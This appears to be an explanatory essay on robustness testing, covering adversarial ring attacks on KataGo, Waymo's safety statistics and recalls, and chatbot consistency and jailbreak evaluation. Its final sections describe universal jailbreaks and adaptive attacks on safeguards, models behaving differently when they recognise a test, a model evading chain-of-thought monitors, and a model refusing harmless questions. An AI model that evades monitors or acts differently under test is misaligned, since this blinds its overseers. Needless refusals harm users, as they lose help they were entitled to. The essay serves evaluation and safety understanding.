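Tseng and colleagues next attacked KataGo's December 2023 network. One new attacker used a different trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Another attacker used a ring. Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 the attackers' win rates had fallen to 0% at 512 visits and 3% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker against the May network, and it won 75% of games at 4,096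 visits with a larger ring. The retraining took 293 days on one V100 chip, or about five weeks on eight.

The second defence was a version of the adversarial training that researchers use for image classifiers. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. Each new KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but the last attacker still won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defences. The final network was a little weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the original KataGo, though it remained far above human level.

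The third defence was a new network design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so its layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might make large rings hard to judge. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It reached the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. In one position, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% although Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%. A network that combines both designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), recognises rings better, but Tseng and colleagues still class it as vulnerable.

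| Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023), two-stone trick | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023), ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024), ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
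| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row's 10% is lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues estimated because Tseng and colleagues used a higher estimate of the computing needed to train KataGo. The percentages include all the earlier training that an attacker was built on. This explains most of the 467%, since the transformer took little computing to train and its attacker started from the original attacker. Retraining that attacker took about three-quarters as much computing as training the transformer, so this attack did not meet the researchers' own standard for low computing use.

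Knowing about the flaw did not make it easy to remove. A person who can defend against one ring attack can almost certainly defend against the others, because to a person they all call for the same response. The networks learned to handle the rings they had trained on, but could not reliably handle rings of another size or shape.

### How far deeper search helps

At realistic levels, more search made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. The original attacker's win rate fell from 97% at 4,096 visits to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two higher levels. A program with unlimited search would never make a mistake, but even ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

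Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. At 1,600 visits KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten, and at 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. They then tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost at one million visits, and it did not find the right move in any of them, even at a billion visits.

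Search relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so it can miss a capture that lies too many moves ahead. The attacker seems to have learned to exploit this by training against deeper search. In games against KataGo at ten million visits, the ring could no longer be saved an average of 8.4 moves before its capture, compared with 6.4 moves with less search.

Search helped the network that had gone through nine rounds of training more. The separately trained attacker's win rate against it fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so a tester with only the separately trained attacker might have concluded too early that 4,096 visits were enough.

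### Why skill was not evidence about the ring

KataGo's rating summarises its results against the opponents it has played. In self-play, its opponent is a copy of itself. If the network wrongly rates rings as safe, the copy does too and has no reason to attack them, so KataGo is rarely punished for making one and has little chance to correct the error. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the flaw but have not proved it.

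Even if rings do turn up occasionally, they hardly affect the average. Suppose a ring appears in one game in 100,000, and KataGo wins 3% of those games and 99% of all others. Its overall win rate is

0.99999 × 0.99 + 0.00001 × 0.03 ≈ 0.98999.

Fixing the flaw completely would raise this win rate to 99%, too small a change for any practical tournament to detect. But an opponent who can produce a ring in every game cuts the win rate to 3%. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes a related distinction between superhuman play, which means doing better than people or other strong opponents, and perfect play, which means choosing a best move from every legal position. A high rating is evidence only of superhuman play.

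Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw. Ordinary players had little reason to try a strange strategy that seemed to lose.

Extra skill may have made this weakness worse. As Tseng and colleagues trained their transformer, and a small convolutional network for comparison, both became stronger but lost more often to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues noticed that a very early version of KataGo made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save its large groups. But the original attacker had trained mainly to beat strong networks, and weaker ones have other flaws. One intermediate version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that moved at random. The results therefore show that skill does not guarantee robustness, but not that it generally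 reduces it.

### The position in 2026

KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks in May 2024 and have continued to update the software. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks because they would have had to adapt their own software, and nobody seems to have published a test of them since. It is therefore unknown whether the ring still works against the newest versions. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists the attacks on KataGo among the imperfections of programs trained this way.

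Go may be unusually easy to attack, because the opponent chooses half the moves and can spend a hundred of them steering towards a strange position. This takes room, since the ring attacks work only on boards of about 11 by 11 or larger. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected it to favour the defender. Programs play it far better than people do, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and playing robustly need not conflict with playing well.

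Evidence from other games is mixed. *GARIP* (2026) describes an experiment in which new opponents trained against frozen self-play programs in Connect Four, Othello, Hex and a small form of Japanese chess. In Connect Four and Othello, programs trained by ordinary self-play were easier to exploit than those trained by a method that uses a running average as a moving reference. In another of the games, ordinary self-play produced the program that was hardest to exploit, and the new opponent won only about a quarter of the time. These were small programs with brief training, so the results are weak evidence about other superhuman systems. The Go results prove that a highly skilled program can have a glaring weakness, but they don't establish how often this happens.

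Finding the flaw required a lot of access to KataGo. The original attacker played about a million games, and its makers had to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, although they did not need to see its weights. Using the flaw required much less. Pelrine needed only game records and practice, and the original attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo without training against either. Keeping a program private may therefore delay an attack, but it offers limited protection if a similar program is public.

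The flaw does little harm in Go, because a lost game has almost no consequences and rings are rare in normal play. KataGo is still excellent for practice, so releasing it was reasonable even with hindsight. But rings are rare only when opponents aren't trying to exploit the flaw. If money or safety depended on the result, KataGo's record against ordinary opponents would be a poor guide to the risk.

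## Robotaxis: good averages and rare road conditions

Few people try to make a driverless taxi crash, so its record in ordinary traffic is a better guide to how dangerous it is than KataGo's record against ordinary opponents was to its robustness. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that we can learn little about them even from a very long record, and a car with a good average can still handle an uncommon situation badly.

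Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The evidence from those miles is about the whole vehicle system, which includes trained networks, sensors, maps, other software and remote staff who respond to the cars' requests for information. A low crash rate shows that the system works, but not that each network is robust, because another part may catch a network's mistakes.

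### The rule of three

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance p of a fatal crash, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e⁻ᵖⁿ. If a fleet has driven n miles without a fatal crash, p is probably not large, or a crash would have happened by now. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

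e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works for any rare event, so if robotaxis passed 3,000 school buses without a mistake, we could say with 95% confidence that their error rate is below about one in 1,000.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. Such a record would only show that the cars are probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% takes far more miles. A count of N random events is uncertain by about 1.96 × √N, which is 20% of N when N is about 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths take about 8.8 billion miles.

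Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to 275 million, but they do not complete the demonstration, because the 275 million figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one fatal crash, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million.

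The figure of 1.09 is also a national average that includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo has mostly driven on city streets. Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report deaths separately.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

Engineers had already met this problem in aircraft software. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a common target for flight-critical systems, at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or about 340 years on a thousand computers in parallel.

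An alternative is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as before.

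Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a clean record should lead us to expect. Suppose we begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally credible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

∫ t e⁻ᶜᵗ × e⁻ᶜᵗ dc = 1/2,

where c is the failure rate and the integral runs over all its possible values. So a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has only an even chance of driving the next 100 million without one. Strong evidence of other kinds could justify more confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good engineering practice, or a good record with similar products, could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

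Cars are easier to evaluate than aircraft. At 30 miles an hour, the death rate with human drivers is about one per three million hours, roughly 300 times the aircraft target. A large fleet can therefore gather useful evidence within years, but only by carrying passengers on public roads. Evidence from 271 million driverless miles could not have been available before the decision to allow driverless cars.

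Both arguments also assume that the software stays the same. After an update, the old miles are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the relevant behaviour did not change. A fleet driving five million miles a week would need 55 weeks to reach 275 million miles, but Waymo began replacing its release of 20 August 2025 on 5 November, 11 weeks later. At that pace, each version would drive about 55 million miles before its replacement began.

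Waymo replies that vehicle safety researchers routinely pool data from different versions, and that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much good the service has done so far. It also doesn't seem to have made the recent software look safer than it is. In its first 71.1 million miles, Waymo had 34 crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle. Its latest figures imply about 46 more in the following 200 million miles, about half the earlier rate, though changes in method or in where the cars drive may explain some of the drop. Even with a falling average, the newest version could have a new fault.

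### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they allow a proper comparison. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025. Its data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires from operators of driverless cars. Its human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and state mileage data for the same places and the same types of vehicle and road.

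Waymo's rate was significantly lower for crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest part of the reduction. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions involving an injury (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer involving an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common with Waymo, though the rarest types may have had too few crashes to detect a difference.

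Waymo's figures to June 2026, for almost five times the distance, are similar:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The 95% reduction in the top row is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over the same distance, so the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report, so the count may still rise.

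The improvement also varies with the kind of crash and the city. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections against an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes against an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the front-to-rear figure includes other drivers running into the back of its cars. Injury crashes fell by 90% in San Francisco and by 65% in Los Angeles. Most of that difference arises because the benchmark rate for human drivers is almost three times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. Waymo's own rate was also slightly lower in San Francisco.

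### What outsiders dispute

Waymo's researchers produced both sets of figures. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the 56.7-million-mile study after peer review. Anyone can download Waymo's data and repeat the calculations, but outsiders rely on the company for the number of miles driven.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that a low rate of minor crashes does not establish a low rate of deaths. He also objects to using the average driver as a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or in old cars. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study covering 25 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven vehicles overall, and 90%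 fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain little of the gap, but the study doesn't compare Waymo with careful drivers alone.

The benchmark for injuries is also partly an estimate, because police never hear about many human crashes. Waymo's researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raise the human rate to match. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 48% lower than theirs, without the correction as well. Only a very large error would reverse the result, so the claim that Waymo has fewer injury crashes on city streets looks sound. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had too few miles, and snow, which rarely falls in its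 cities.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In late 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

The cause was an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. Its release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, the new version sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, and the car then drove off to clear the path. The priority-vehicle feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Driverless cars usually rely on trained networks for such predictions, but Waymo's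 account doesn't specify whether a network was responsible here.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the fault.

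The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 incidents by then and asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school pick-up and drop-off. In an email of 24 November, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it would comply (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

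On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was loading children, then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator. Remote assistance, the car's fallback, had failed, and the November software fix could not have prevented that. Five human drivers also passed the same bus.

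On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete, so the update did not end the problem. The rate per mile may well have fallen, though, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while the period after the fix was almost a year and the fleet grew during it.

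None of the events in the recall was a collision, so they could not change the crash rates in the table, however often they occurred. Even one additional serious crash would have reduced the improvement only from about 95% to 93%. The danger would be concentrated on children getting on and off school buses, and Waymo drives only a tiny share of its miles near them.

### Closed lanes, hand signals and floodwater

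Problems in freeway construction zones also recurred after a fix. On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

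The problem returned in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, counts at least eight cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more a few days after a software update on 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited three that had entered construction zones near Burlingame and a fourth that had tried to get past a police car slowing the traffic. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes and was still working on a remedy.

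A second recall filed that day concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision. A Waymo had been obeying an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the related software update on 6 November.

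Press reports give different totals for the vehicles covered by the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, while The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871. The smaller number matches the total in the regulator's document on the earlier freeway recall, so someone probably copied it from there.

Waymo also recalled cars in 2026 because they might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had no full remedy at first, so it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps. Narrowing the operating conditions is the quickest protection available because a company can do it before repairing the software.

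The crash statistics cover only surface streets, so they could not have shown how robotaxis would handle closed freeway lanes. They do include crashes like one in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. This crash counts in the averages as one of nearly 200 injury crashes. Investigators have to study the individual case to work out whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

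### How Waymo decides on a release

Waymo's researchers wrote about this limit of averages before any of these recalls. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how the company builds its safety case. The goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the remaining risk is low enough for society to accept. The researchers warned that aggregate measures alone can miss poor performance in single scenarios, and proposed judging individual events as well as overall rates. They called their work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and it does not include the evidence that Waymo's cars are safe.

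A second paper, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, lists 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before each release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Possible faults and foreseeable misuse, with the worst plausible harm from each |
| Cybersecurity | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each written requirement |
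| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous moves by other road users, compared with a reference such as a model of an alert human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Obedience to traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
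| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause severe injuries |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve serious open issues on time |
| Field safety | Continuous monitoring of the fleet, with power to suspend some or all of the service |

The expert responsible for each method reports on the proposed release. A committee of senior managers then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No formula combines the 12 results, and no criterion outranks the others, but a single event can block a release. Favarò and colleagues say this has happened.

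The Safety Board also decides how a release may be used. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software to the fleet in stages, cap the total mileage and divide the permitted miles between cities. The mileage cap limits harm even when the failure rate is unknown, because the expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the distance. If a release caused one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 200,000 miles would limit the expected number of serious crashes to 0.2 while Waymo monitors it for problems.

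### The criteria and the events of 2025 and 2026

The school-bus fault involved a conflict between two of the criteria. One penalises cars that obstruct other traffic, and another requires them to obey the law. Beside a stopped school bus, the August 2025 software sometimes wrongly put the first ahead of the second. A review that scored each criterion separately could easily miss this unless someone tested the new predictions beside a loading bus.

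The staged rollout did not catch the fault either, since the first known case came after wide deployment. Small early stages are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault appears on average once in a million miles, a first stage of 500,000 miles has a 61% chance of missing it. Staged deployment is much better at limiting the damage from common faults.

Monitoring worked better. Police had issued no citation for the first school-bus event, but Waymo found it in its own data and began installing a fix 44 days later. A car company that had to wait for customers to visit a garage could hardly have fixed its cars as quickly. But central control also means that every car has the same fault at once. A careless human driver endangers the children on one route, whereas Waymo's recall report listed the defect in all 3,067 of its vehicles.

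Waymo was less successful at judging whether its fixes had worked. Its cars kept passing school buses after the first remedy and entered closed freeway lanes again after the second. The rule of three shows why a short period without failures is weak evidence that a fix has worked. If a fault had affected one in 500 encounters with construction zones, Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and many times more to show that the fault had nearly disappeared. A simulator can produce that many encounters quickly, but only of the kinds its designers have thought of.

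Waymo also suspended service inconsistently. It restricted freeway driving in April after six incidents, none of which the recall report describes as a collision, but it kept driving at school times in Austin after the school district had reported 19 incidents. Avoiding school routes for a few hours a day would have been a small restriction, and the later incidents suggest that Waymo trusted its fix too soon. In November, it halted freeway driving only after California had barred its cars.

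Outsiders can't tell from Waymo's published criteria whether these releases met its own standards. Favarò and colleagues deliberately left numerical targets out of the 2025 paper because, they argued, industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), a summary for the public, says there is no agreement yet on how a company should show that it is ready. The August 2025 release may have missed a target for obeying traffic law, and the Safety Board may have chosen to overlook the miss. Or the release may have met a target that was too loose to catch a few violations involving school buses. Waymo would need a stricter board in the first case and a stricter test in the second.

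## Chatbots: consistency, misuse and the choice to release

Waymo can keep its cars out of fog or off the freeway, but a general chatbot has to handle almost anything people type. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a deep network that takes in text, and often images, and writes a reply one small piece at a time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next piece and usually picks one partly at random, so it may answer the same question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow.

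The makers of a chatbot need to know whether it answers reliably when an ordinary user repeats or rewords a question, and whether its safeguards hold against people who want harmful help, for example with making a weapon. These are separate matters, because a model can be perfectly consistent at arithmetic and still give useful advice to someone planning to poison another person.

### Sixteen tries at an easy question

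*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, the order or the layout but call for the same skill. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked each of 18 models every question six times.

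The usual score is the share of single tries that are right. The stricter score is the chance that a model gets 16 tries right without a mistake, four at each question in a family. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four of those tries, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. Multiplying these chances for the four questions gives the family's score. A single wrong answer in six cuts a question's chance from 1 to 5/15, or one third, so occasional slips are expensive.

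| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter score. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on all 16.

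If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 0.978¹⁶ ≈ 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time because most of its mistakes fell on a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can correct occasional mistakes, but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

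Rewording a question can change whether a model answers correctly more often than repeating it does. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four older models on about 400 questions, using seven equivalent wordings of each question and asking each wording five times. In 11 of 12 comparisons, rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, more often than repeating did. On one set of questions, the small model Qwen-3 8B switched between right and wrong in 6.6% of repeats and 17.2% of rewordings. A tester who repeats a single wording will therefore overestimate how consistent a model is. The best models show a similar pattern. When one of the top 12 models in the test by Kelly and colleagues made a mistake in a family of four questions, it usually got only one of them wrong.

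About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects. A company can make a model more reliable on text by letting it reason for longer before it answers, but this hardly helps with images. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

These scores do not show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. The questions were also harder for people than the title suggests. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try, even though the researchers had already discarded every question that fewer than three in four people had solved. Nobody tested whether people could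 get all 16 tries right, so the results show that the models are inconsistent but not that they are less consistent than people.

Safeguards against misuse can make a model less reliable. Only Anthropic's models refused any of these harmless questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, which lowered its stricter score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Looking for a way past the safeguards

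Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Many also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and replies and block the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets past these safeguards. In red-teaming, people or programs search for jailbreaks so that the developer can block them. In a bug bounty, the developer pays outsiders who find one. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful help.

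A low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A company that notices the failed attempts can close the account before one succeeds, so monitoring users is part of the defence.

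Many tests use a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Developers have often seen the list, or similar attacks, and trained the model to resist them. A real attacker, however, changes approach after a failure. The image-classifier defences that failed under adaptive attack had passed their original tests for much the same reason. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 published defences for language models, most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some developers now go beyond fixed lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on that model's tests and risks, covers attacks spread over several turns of conversation as well as static ones.

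Different tests of similar safeguards can give different impressions, as Anthropic's work on classifiers shows. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues report that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a bug bounty on an earlier version, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on a whole set of harmful questions. But that version refused far too many harmless requests. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more usable version, and within about a week four people had passed every level of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

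The time experts need to jailbreak a model is more informative than a success rate on a list. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported such times in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold improvement, though seven hours is still only a day's work. The measured time is also an upper limit on the effort required, since a different expert might be quicker. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

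Newer models can be easier to jailbreak than older ones. OpenAI found regressions in its November models' resistance to jailbreaks, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' system card. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the models refuse, which Mowshowitz says only partly solved the problem.

### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a dangerous answer each time someone uses it. By the formula for repeated attacks, the chance of at least one such answer is about 1% in a test of 10,000 prompts and 99.995% in 10 million uses. A popular chatbot can reach 10 million uses in well under a day. By the rule of three, a test with no failures in 10,000 prompts shows only that the failure rate is probably below about one in 3,300, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in 10 million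 uses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to get more information from a small test. The method looks at each request's chance of producing a failure, called its elicitation probability, rather than only at whether a single reply failed. Researchers can measure this probability by running the request many times, or by calculating how likely the model is to write one particular harmful reply. A request that produces a failure once in 10,000 tries and one that does so once in a billion would both look safe in an ordinary test, although the first is far more dangerous.

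The method extrapolates from the riskiest requests in the test. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = A × n⁻ᵏ,

and they fit the constants A and k to the ten riskiest requests. Say Q is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 10,000 at n = 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, the left-hand side has fallen from 6 to 4, a drop of one third. Each further tenfold increase in n removes another third, which gives 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore succeed about once in 60 tries, even though the riskiest in a test of 1,000 succeeded only about once in 10,000.

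When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, only 72% of forecasts for the riskiest request came that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error because it gives the developer false confidence.

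This accuracy is useful for a problem on which an ordinary test gives almost no information. But the method assumes that requests in live use come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues had a language model write the requests, and it did not adapt them to the replies. Such a forecast can estimate what happens when many more people try the same sort of thing, but it cannot account for someone inventing a new approach.

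### Models that recognise a test

Every one of these tests assumes that a model behaves in testing as it will in use. Suppose a model deceives its users in 10% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a failure rate of

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0% = 1%,

a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

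*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, according to Mowshowitz's list of highlights from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The two findings together are worse than either alone, because reading this reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a model is behaving well only because it has spotted a test.

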